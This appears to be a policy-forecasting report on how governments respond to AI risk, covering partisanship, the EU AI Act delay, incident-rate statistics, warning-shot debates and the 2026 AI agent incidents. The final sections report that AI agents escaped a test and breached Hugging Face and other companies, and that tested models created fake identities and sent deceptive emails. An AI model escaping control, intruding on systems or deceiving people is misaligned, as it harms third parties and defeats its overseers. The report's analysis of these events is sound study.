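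Both studies also suggest that c changes with time and subject. Parinandi and colleagues found that legislators' votes on AI were at first less partisan than their votes on other subjects, but were more partisan by 2022. In the four cases that Jacobson and colleagues studied, the framing of the problem mattered as much as the technology. Idaho's Republican legislature unanimously passed a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial, after the sponsors dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of racial bias and kept only a transparency requirement. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill to restrict facial recognition won support from some of the same Republicans. Six academics had supported that bill at hearings, and none had testified on the insurance bill.

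Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement across parties is easier when AI seems to create a new problem than when it revives an old dispute. By that logic, the threat of catastrophe might divide the parties less than algorithmic discrimination does. But the strong measures such a threat might require would probably divide them more, because the legislators disagreed most about formal regulation and the size of government.

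These state data all end by 2022, when few legislators were thinking about AI catastrophe. Later examples suggest that party is a crude measure of Z. Colorado and Connecticut both had Democratic governors, but their AI laws moved in opposite directions in 2026. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation during his successful campaign for governor, although Leading the Future had spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements supporting him, as NDTV Profit reports.

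### Europe without a new president

The European Union also loosened its rules, without a change of government comparable to the American one. It passed the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026, delaying obligations for high-risk systems before they took effect. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The European Parliament moved to the right in the 2024 elections, but EU politics changed much less than American politics.

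The delay is evidence that a government can retreat from AI rules without a Trump. European officials faced the same competitive pressure as American ones, since strict rules might leave their companies further behind those of the United States and China. Adding this pressure to the worked example shows what the European case can identify. Let k be its effect, and suppose that perceived risk rose by one point on both sides of the Atlantic while the response fell by 3 in the United States and by 1 in Europe. Then

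United States: b + k + c = −3

Europe: b + k = −1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c = −2, so the change of president accounts for two of the three points that the United States lost. But the comparison with Europe gives only the sum of b and k, so it can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of competition. Risk might have added 1 point while competition removed 2, or risk might have added nothing while competition removed 1.

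Even the estimate of politics' effect assumes that Europe did not react to American policy. If the EU delayed its rules partly because the US had dropped its own, some of Europe's one-point fall was an indirect result of the US election, and −2 understates the election's effect. The size of Europe's fall also depends on the measure. Trump revoked Biden's order, but Europe only postponed obligations in a law it kept, so a count of laws would show no fall in Europe.

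### Who governs also affects who sounds worried

With more countries, a researcher could compare many changes of government instead of one. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest study of how politicians talk about AI, is a step towards this. It gathered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. It used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and to classify whether each described a threat or an opportunity and what response it favoured. The model identified relevant speeches with 97.8% accuracy when checked against 538 speeches that a researcher had coded by hand.

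Members of governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and to support adoption and investment, while opposition members were more likely to describe it as a threat and to support regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year, though ideology mattered more than whether a party was in government. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten by the radical left described AI as a threat, while between 80% and 86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity.

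This makes the American case harder to interpret. Democrats lost the White House in the 2024 election and were in the minority in Congress afterward. If being in opposition makes politicians stress danger, some of the Democrats' later support for AI rules would have appeared without any new evidence of risk. Likewise, some Republican enthusiasm for AI may have resulted from taking office. Chueri and Törnberg say that they found an association, which doesn't prove that entering government has an effect, and that speeches are not enacted policy. They studied jobs and working conditions, so applying their result to catastrophic risk is a guess.

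Their data contain another pattern that a forecaster might mistake for b. Across 33 countries, speeches that described AI as a threat mostly called for regulation or restrictions, while speeches that described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly called for investment. This doesn't establish that perceived risk leads to regulation, because politicians who already want to restrain companies have a reason to stress the threat, and those who want investment have a reason to stress the opportunity. Ideology can produce the whole pattern even if no speaker changed position because of new information about risk.

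### Elections can be part of the response

Holding the governing party constant isolates the effect of risk only if perceived risk doesn't influence who wins elections. When voters worry about AI and elect people who promise to restrain it, the election is part of society's response, so holding the party constant removes part of the effect the forecaster wants to measure.

In the worked example, b = 1 and the two parties' responses differ by 4 points. Suppose each extra point of perceived risk also raises the more cautious party's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. On average over several elections, one more point of perceived risk then adds 1 point of caution directly and 0.25 × 4 = 1 point by changing which party wins, for a total of 2. A comparison limited to years with the same party in power would measure only the direct effect, which is half the total.

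To predict the response to a crisis that will last a few weeks, a forecaster needs the direct effect, because the government already in office will be the one responding. A forecast for the next ten years also has to include elections.

Controlling for the election result can also create a false link between risk and the response. A governing party may lose because voters fear AI or because prices have risen. Among places where the governing party lost, those with little fear of AI will therefore more often have high inflation. Parinandi and colleagues found that higher inflation was associated with fewer AI laws. The places with less fear would then pass fewer laws partly because of inflation, and the estimate of b would be too large.

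AI played little part in the 2024 US presidential campaign, so a forecaster can reasonably treat that change of government as an outside influence. The November 2026 elections need different treatment because AI was a campaign issue.

### What the midterms add

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, and several of them had campaigned on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centres to help defeat Republican incumbents. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. The new House members include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California.

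Democrats would probably have done well even if AI had not been an issue. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party typically loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The president's unpopularity can explain Republican losses whether or not a place had a dispute over AI.

The election results of candidates backed by AI policy groups don't separate the two effects either. Public First, which supports stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, backed 17 candidates for Congress, and 10 of them won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that voters preferred its lighter approach to regulation. Comparing each candidate's result with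 what the national swing predicted for that seat would be more informative, because it would show whether candidates who promised AI rules did better than expected.

The midterms could still help estimate b, because they moved politics in the opposite direction from 2024. In the worked example, the first election gave b + c = −3. If a later election completely reversed the political change while perceived risk rose by another point, and the response rose by 5, then b − c = 5. Adding the two equations gives 2b = 2, so b = 1. Two opposite elections could therefore substitute for a third observation under one administration.

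The midterms did not completely reverse 2024, however, since Trump remains president. If the new Congress undoes only a fraction f of the earlier change, the second equation becomes b − fc = ΔR, where ΔR is the change in the response. Because f is also unknown, the two equations are not enough to determine b. Suppose the response rises by 2. Then b is 2 if the new Congress makes no difference, 1 if it undoes a quarter of the earlier change, and 0 if it undoes two-thirds.

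ΔR has no value yet. Democrats take over Congress in 2027, but in early December 2026 AP found no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain. Proposals included safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but Trump resisted anything that might slow the industry.

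If Congress passes nothing in 2027, that would not be strong evidence of a low b. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto those that pass, so concern could increase greatly without producing a law. A binding law would be more informative, especially if many Republicans voted for it, because it would have passed despite the president's opposition to binding limits.

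## What can years without a disaster say about the response to one?

Four years without a serious AI incident put a loose upper limit on how often such incidents happen, but they provide no direct evidence of how governments would respond to one. The record's evidence about b comes from alarms, such as the launch of Mythos, and a disaster might move people much more than an alarm does, or in a different direction.

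### Has a serious incident happened?

A serious incident here means a single AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, so deaths from separate events can't be added together to reach the threshold. The threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. No event up to 4 December 2026 clearly meets it, although a few come close enough to need checking.

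The most disruptive event was the failure of US air traffic communications that began on 12 November 2026 and led airlines to cancel more than 18,000 flights. Even at a million dollars per flight, the damage would be about 18 billion dollars. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), citing The Guardian, traces the failure to one faulty router in Arkansas. Outages at banks and technology companies followed within days. According to UNN's *Artificial intelligence may have indirectly triggered a series of large-scale IT outages*, major banks and the National Security Agency named hurried software updates as one possible cause. Companies were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found, and Microsoft alone had released fixes for more than 1,200 of them on 10 November. If that explanation is right, AI contributed to the outages only by finding too many flaws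 for people to repair at once.

Attacks planned with the help of AI have together killed more than 50 people, but no single attack has killed that many. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* (2026) summarises testimony to a British public inquiry about more than 30 such cases worldwide and over 70 deaths. The deadliest attack for which it gives a toll, a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, killed eight people.

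Military deaths are harder to rule out. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) points to armed forces that rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting. If software picks a target and the strike kills 50 people, the strike could count as AI-driven even though officers approved it. The forecasters in the survey named AI-assisted military systems as a likely source of serious incidents, so the threshold doesn't obviously exclude such a strike. Anyone who claims that no serious incident has happened is therefore treating the software as a tool and the people using it as the cause.

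Other thresholds give different answers.

| Threshold | Source | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported harm | AI Incident Database | Yes, many times |
| One death | Vedomosti | Yes, if a pending lawsuit is right about the cause |
| 50 deaths across separate attacks | Head Topics | Yes, if helping the attacker counts as causing the deaths |
| 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars, from an AI malfunction | Metaculus | No clear case |
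| 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars, in one event | Forecasting Research Institute | No clear case; military strikes are disputable |
| 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars | MIT | No |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026, which concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Vedomosti's *ChatGPT убил девушку* (2026) ("ChatGPT killed a young woman") covers a lawsuit in which the family of a 31-year-old in Seattle accuses OpenAI's chatbot of persuading her to give up her epilepsy medicine. She died of complications of the disease. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about malfunctions. The November flight failure could have cost a billion dollars, at about 56,000 dollars per cancelled flight, but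 it wouldn't count because a broken router isn't an AI malfunction. One of the examples of catastrophic harm in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets the highest bar for what counts as a disaster.

Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster provides more responses to study, but to a different kind of event. OpenAI had suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. One of its executives told the inquiry that the company's process for referring cases to the police had improved since the attack, and OpenAI made more than 200 referrals about planned attacks in the third quarter of 2026. This was one company's reaction to eight deaths. To predict from it how a government would react to 5,000 deaths, a forecaster would have to assume that responses follow the same pattern at very different scales.

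### How often incidents happen, and what follows one

Years without a serious incident help us estimate how often such incidents happen, not how strongly society would respond to one. If serious incidents happen at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). This chance is 5% when λ is about 0.75 and smaller at higher rates, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.75 a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound for a record with no incidents is about three divided by the record's length.

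The bound of 0.75 serious incidents a year rules out very little, since that rate would still mean a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of four years without a serious incident is 85%.

A constant rate is also doubtful, since AI systems could do far more in 2026 than in 2022. Suppose the rate doubled each year, from λ to 2λ, 4λ and 8λ. These rates add up to 15λ. The rule of three puts the upper limit of that sum at 3, so λ could be as high as 0.2. The rate in the most recent year could then be as high as 1.6, more than twice the limit for a constant rate.

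Let q be the chance that a serious incident leads to a strong response, such as a binding limit on training the most capable models. A forecaster with no idea of its value might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes's rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the evidence at each value of q. If no serious incident has happened, there are no responses to observe. If q is also unrelated to the incident rate, the evidence is equally probable whether q is 0.1 or 0.9, so the prior doesn't change, even after forty years without an incident.

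A single incident would change the estimate of q considerably. A strong response to an incident has probability q, so observing one would change the prior's flat density to 2q and raise the mean from 0.5 to 2/3. The probability that q lies below x would then be x², so the 95% interval would run from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

| Evidence | Mean of q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
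| One incident, strong response | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| One incident, weak response | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.84 |
| Five incidents, all with strong responses | 0.86 | 0.54 to above 0.99 |

It would take at least five strong responses in a row to lift the whole interval above one half. The estimate also depends on the prior. A pessimist whose prior has a mean of 0.25 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3) would raise that mean only to 0.40 after one strong response.

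A long-range forecast needs both λ, the average number of incidents per year, and q, the chance that an incident brings a strong response. The chance of at least one strong response within ten years is 1 − e^(−10λq). If λ is 0.1, this chance is 10% when q is 0.1 and 59% when q is 0.9. More years without an incident would lower the estimate of λ, but they wouldn't help us estimate q.

### Why nothing happened

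The quiet years would be evidence about q if the same caution that prevents incidents also shapes the response to them. Suppose a forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful society has 0.1 serious incidents a year and a 90% chance of responding strongly to each, while a careless one has 0.4 a year and a 10% chance. The probability of four years without a serious incident is 67% in a careful society and 20% in a careless one, so four such years raise the probability that society is careful from 50% to 77%, and the expected value of q from 0.50 to 0.71.

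That gain disappears if AI systems were too weak to cause a serious incident. Both societies would then have been equally likely to avoid one, and q would stay at 0.50. So a forecaster needs to know why there were no disasters before drawing conclusions from their absence. Caution, weak systems and luck are all plausible explanations. If caution kept the rate down, it should stay down for as long as the precautions keep pace with the technology. If the systems were too weak, the early years are irrelevant to the later ones, and if it was luck, the true rate is higher than the record suggests.

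There is some evidence for each explanation. OpenAI's police referrals are a precaution that may have stopped attacks. But the same inquiry heard that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on how to launch terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models, so the precautions were far from complete. The weakness of the models is the natural explanation for the lack of a disaster in 2023, but it explains 2026 less well. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a hacking group that used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. No major institution collapsed, but the tools were evidently capable of doing harm.

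The strongest evidence for luck is a military near miss that Big Technology also recounts. Armed US troops were about to board a Chinese ship, with aircraft overhead, when commanders called off the operation because they realised they were relying on a chatbot's inaccurate output. The incident could also be evidence of caution, because somebody checked. Which reading is right depends on whether the check was routine or someone happened to notice.

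A full record of near misses would help show why no disaster has happened. If caution was the reason, the record should contain many near misses that safeguards stopped. If it was luck, there should be many that only chance stopped, and if AI systems were too weak to cause a disaster, there should be very few of any kind. No such record exists. Big Technology notes that much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from the AI companies themselves. The number of known near misses therefore depends on how hard the companies look for them and how many they choose to disclose.

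### Would a disaster change anything?

With no cases to study, people have argued about q from analogy. lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, made the optimistic case in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. Sceptics had pointed out that Covid-19 killed millions of people without prompting much effort to prevent the next pandemic. lc replied that most people saw Covid as a natural event, whereas they could blame a company for a disaster caused by an AI laboratory. People could also blame a company for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and regulation then made new US nuclear plants uneconomic even though the accident did not conclusively kill anyone. If the press could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company, lc expected "a near shutdown of AI research".

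Commenters disputed different steps in this argument. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now calls for a halt to frontier AI development, thought a disaster could as easily speed up the arrival of advanced AI as delay it. Another commenter accepted that a large disaster would bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small disasters caused by weaker systems were more likely. A third pointed out that AI could cause a disaster and the public might never agree that AI was the cause.

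Four months later Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, made the pessimistic case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He treated Covid as a test of whether governments respond sensibly to a warning shot. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them, had few defenders and little money behind it. Yet governments didn't ban it even after a pandemic that some people suspected had started in a laboratory. He reasoned that governments would also fail to respond sensibly to a warning shot from AI, which is a harder case because AI has enormous commercial support and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

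Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that Covid is only one example, and that governments can be competent at one task and hopeless at another. Going by the table above, even a forecaster who counts Covid as a serious incident with a weak response should still allow values of q up to 0.84. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which favours Soares, since a great many people want AI. A different objection was that a warning shot need not work through governments, because it might persuade developers to adopt particular safety techniques without any new law.

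lc and Soares disagree less than their titles suggest. lc predicts a strong response if blame is clear, and Soares relies on a case in which blame was never settled. Covid therefore doesn't test lc's prediction. It does show how a disaster can fail to produce the clear blame on which the prediction depends.

People might also clearly blame AI for a disaster and still learn the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster humanity survives will probably come from a fairly weak AI system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could reply that the terrorist was the danger, and that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Or they could say that the terrorist got past the safeguards because the system was too stupid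 to notice, and that a smarter system would fix the problem. In both cases P rises, and the response speeds up AI development.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

A framework associated with MIRI, published in August 2026, turns these objections into eight conditions an event must meet to bring about effective action. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help.

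| Condition | Meaning | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible |
| Timely | It leaves enough time to prevent something worse | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short period | Yes |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Probably |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Doubtful |
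| Backlash | People turn against AI development | Doubtful |
| Policy ready | A workable measure already has advocates | Depends on preparation |

Such a pandemic is plausible because AI can already help with some of the work. Big Technology cites an Anthropic report about a scientist who used Claude to plan research that could introduce mutations into bird flu and make it spread more easily. But a severe pandemic might not serve as a warning about AI, because it might occupy governments completely while AI development continued.

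Attribution is the condition a pandemic is least likely to meet. Scientists still argue about where Covid came from, and they haven't settled where the 1918 influenza began. Proving that AI helped would be harder still, because a virus designed with a chatbot's advice might look no different from any other. The developer's records could prove it, but only if the attacker used a model on the developer's own servers and the developer had kept the conversations and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or download a model that nobody monitors.

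Even firm proof that AI had helped cause an outbreak might not produce a backlash. AI would probably also help to design the vaccines and track the outbreak, so it would look to many people like part of the cure. Governments could spend heavily on masks, vaccines and early detection, a sensible response to pandemics, without restricting the development of more powerful AI.

Since the condition concerns what people believe, a disaster that AI didn't cause could also serve as a warning. The November flight failure came close to this. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) concludes that AI was unlikely to be the direct cause and complains that nobody believes it. People also disagree about real AI misbehaviour. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that alarming reports about AI agents in 2026, including those about the Hugging Face hack, were soon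 followed by "debunkings" that blamed poor programming or lax security.

Requiring eight conditions makes success look unlikely almost automatically. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, since a disaster that shocks people is also more likely to make them angry, and some may not be necessary. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 is a useful check on whether all eight are needed. The jailbreak that prompted it had caused no visible disaster, so it wasn't visceral in the framework's sense, but officials had no doubt that AI was the source of the danger, and they had a measure they could readily take.

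The directive shows that a government can act on AI without a disaster. It doesn't refute the framework, which is about action strong enough to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The directive didn't stop anyone from training more capable models than the two it covered. It wouldn't even have met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a government restricting an AI release, because both models were already out.

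### Attention without a disaster

Some people who worry about AI think the debate puts too much weight on disasters. They argue that job losses, expert warnings and minor incidents can keep raising concern, and that politicians also have a personal reason to listen, because an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

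The record gives this view some support. Local officials became keener on regulation after ChatGPT's release, which involved no disaster. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that "superintelligence is arriving" after an Anthropic mathematician made an unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the warning by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Many people had expected only a catastrophe to produce such a demand, but an apparent advance in mathematics had prompted this one. It came from only one member of Congress, however, and had led to nothing binding by early December.

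If attention does build gradually, the quiet years are evidence about b at the levels of perceived risk that people have already reached. They don't show how far the response would jump after a disaster, and growing attention could make that jump larger or smaller. More people would have a policy ready and would recognise what had happened, which is why *Will there be warning shots?* urges governments to prepare beforehand. But an event that everyone expected is less of a shock. The same supplement describes the public reaction to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug", and predicts that each slightly worse case will attract less notice because people have heard something like it before.

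## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 supply the missing observation?

The incidents supplied part of it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, which gave politicians a clear warning to react to. But the breach physically hurt nobody, several of the measures that followed were already in preparation, and by 4 December the federal government had adopted no binding rule in response. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of how governments react to a near miss than of how they would react to mass casualties.

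### What happened

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could hack. The agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the OpenAI report summarised in Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

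The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models that the public uses. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement.

Hugging Face published this account on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent ran on or who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its own role publicly on 21 July. Congress was alarmed that a leading developer had lost control of its own agents, which became known only because OpenAI disclosed it.

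Similar disclosures followed within weeks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta became the third large developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that one of its models had breached another company during safety testing. A contractor had set up the test wrongly, giving the model internet access. The model broke into an unnamed company's service and made unauthorised changes. The contractor said the incident Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier involved the same type of mistake.

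The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

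These disclosures amount to roughly one observation for estimating b, because they all came from security tests of the same generation of models, they became public within about a month, and the same politicians reacted to them.

### The response from July to December

Congress responded first, though only with a proposed bill. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model does something risky that its developer didn't intend, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.

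The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has six sponsors from both parties. Besides its audits and incident reports, the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Companies that refuse would face civil or criminal penalties.

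The White House relied on cooperation. On 4 August it met the leading companies and settled how the voluntary review of new models would work, but it didn't publish the terms. Nolan reports that they appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to limit how a company's own staff use a model while officials review it. Officials may have added that limit because an unreleased internal model had driven most of the July attack, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the terms.

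More proposals followed in late summer. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

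Republican leaders were divided. WLRN reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was helping to revise an AI safety bill he first introduced in 2023. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The next day Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He was answering the heads of several AI companies, who had just called for slower development.

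On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The one-page text is entirely voluntary and has four layers of checks: internal controls on dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, a team to verify those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it with the voluntary commitments that Joe Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. The federal government had returned to the same type of instrument after three years of progress in AI and a real loss of control.

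A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the following day. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to be liable for harm their agents do, as manufacturers are for faulty products. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the White House's description of the accord as "morally binding", because a company could decide it no longer felt bound. The senators did not agree on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

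Also on 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Lau and colleagues report that in November more than two dozen House members joined the new AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response.

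### Was any of it binding?

By 4 December the breach had led to no binding federal rule on the safety of advanced models. In *United States*, a survey of the new requirements, the lawyer Tam notes that the proposals in Congress had not yet become law. AP reported that several were still circulating in early December.

A few measures come close. Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the accord, but it binds federal agencies only to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It places no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November on renting restricted chips is binding, but it addresses Chinese access to computing power. The FTC's investigation could end in an enforceable order, but it had not produced one.

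The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter point out that regulators might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and that courts might come to see the four layers as the reasonable standard of care. But the law can also discourage caution. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down.

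States did have binding rules. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These requirements matter for the overall level of caution, but most of them can't be a response to the July incidents, because legislators had already approved them or were working on them by then.

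### How much did the breach cause?

To claim that the breach changed the response, a forecaster first has to estimate how the response would have developed without it. The effect is the difference between the observed response and that estimate.

Suppose members of Congress proposed two bills on advanced AI in May, four in June and twelve in August. August had eight more than June, but if the monthly number would have kept rising by two, August would have had eight bills anyway, and the breach added only four. If the number would have kept doubling, August would have had sixteen, and the breach would appear to have reduced it by four. Two months of earlier data are too few to show which trend is right.

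The number of AI bills in state legislatures was in fact rising steeply. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 by July 2026, compared with the trade association's count of 1,134 for all of 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but the number had already risen by more than half before the breach could have had much effect.

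Federal proposals were also increasing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how Trump's order on voluntary review, OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, and a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan all appeared within a few days in early June. Kelley (2026) covered the draft bill on 4 June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, and Obernolte and Trahan led the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Before OpenAI disclosed its role, Senator Mark Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency. Even the FTC's investigation began before the disclosure, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

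The dates of the main examples don't support Crowell & Moring's claim that the recent breaches helped to prompt the wave of state laws, including the Illinois audits. California's law had been in force for six months by July, and the Illinois audit law also predates the breach.

The content of the proposals is better evidence of an effect. Subramanyam asked for containment language because of the breach, Gottheimer and Lawler cited it as a reason for their bill, and the hearing examined it directly. This doesn't prove that Congress produced more bills because of the breach, but the breach clearly changed what some of them were about. After July, more of the federal debate concerned what powerful models might do by themselves, whereas much of it had previously concerned what people might do with them.

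From mid-September, it is harder to attribute responses to the breach. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", the company heads made their appeal, and candidates were campaigning on AI. Newer models were also more capable, which might have raised concern even if every test had gone well. The best period for studying the breach's effects is therefore the seven and a half weeks between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the appeal of 12 September. That period includes the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, but not the accord or the hearing.

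A comparison group would help with the rest. The number of bills on children's use of chatbots or on data centres should have grown with the election campaign, but those bills had little to do with escaped agents. If the number of bills on controlling agents tripled while the number of those other bills doubled, the extra growth would be a rough estimate of the effect of the breach. The estimate would be too low if the breach also led to more of the other bills by drawing attention to AI in general. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

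Polls show no clear jump in public concern after the summer's events. In September, a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but YouGov (2026) had already found 71% giving that answer to a similar question in early May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In May, 77% of voters called the issue extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

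The difference between 71% and 64% doesn't show that concern fell, because the pollsters and their wording differed. The surveys also miss any increase in worry among people who already thought AI was moving too fast. Still, they suggest that the public was concerned before the breach, which probably gave politicians an occasion to act on that concern. Similarly, ChatGPT's release had made local officials more supportive of regulation without much changing the specific harms they expected.

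### Two scores for the same months

As after ChatGPT's release, the strength of the response depends on whether a forecaster counts activity or rules.

| Federal action | Binding on companies by 4 December? | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | No, pending | A sponsor cited the escaped model |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | No, pending | Lead sponsors had an earlier draft in June |
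| Review framework, 4 August | No, voluntary | Trump had ordered it in June |
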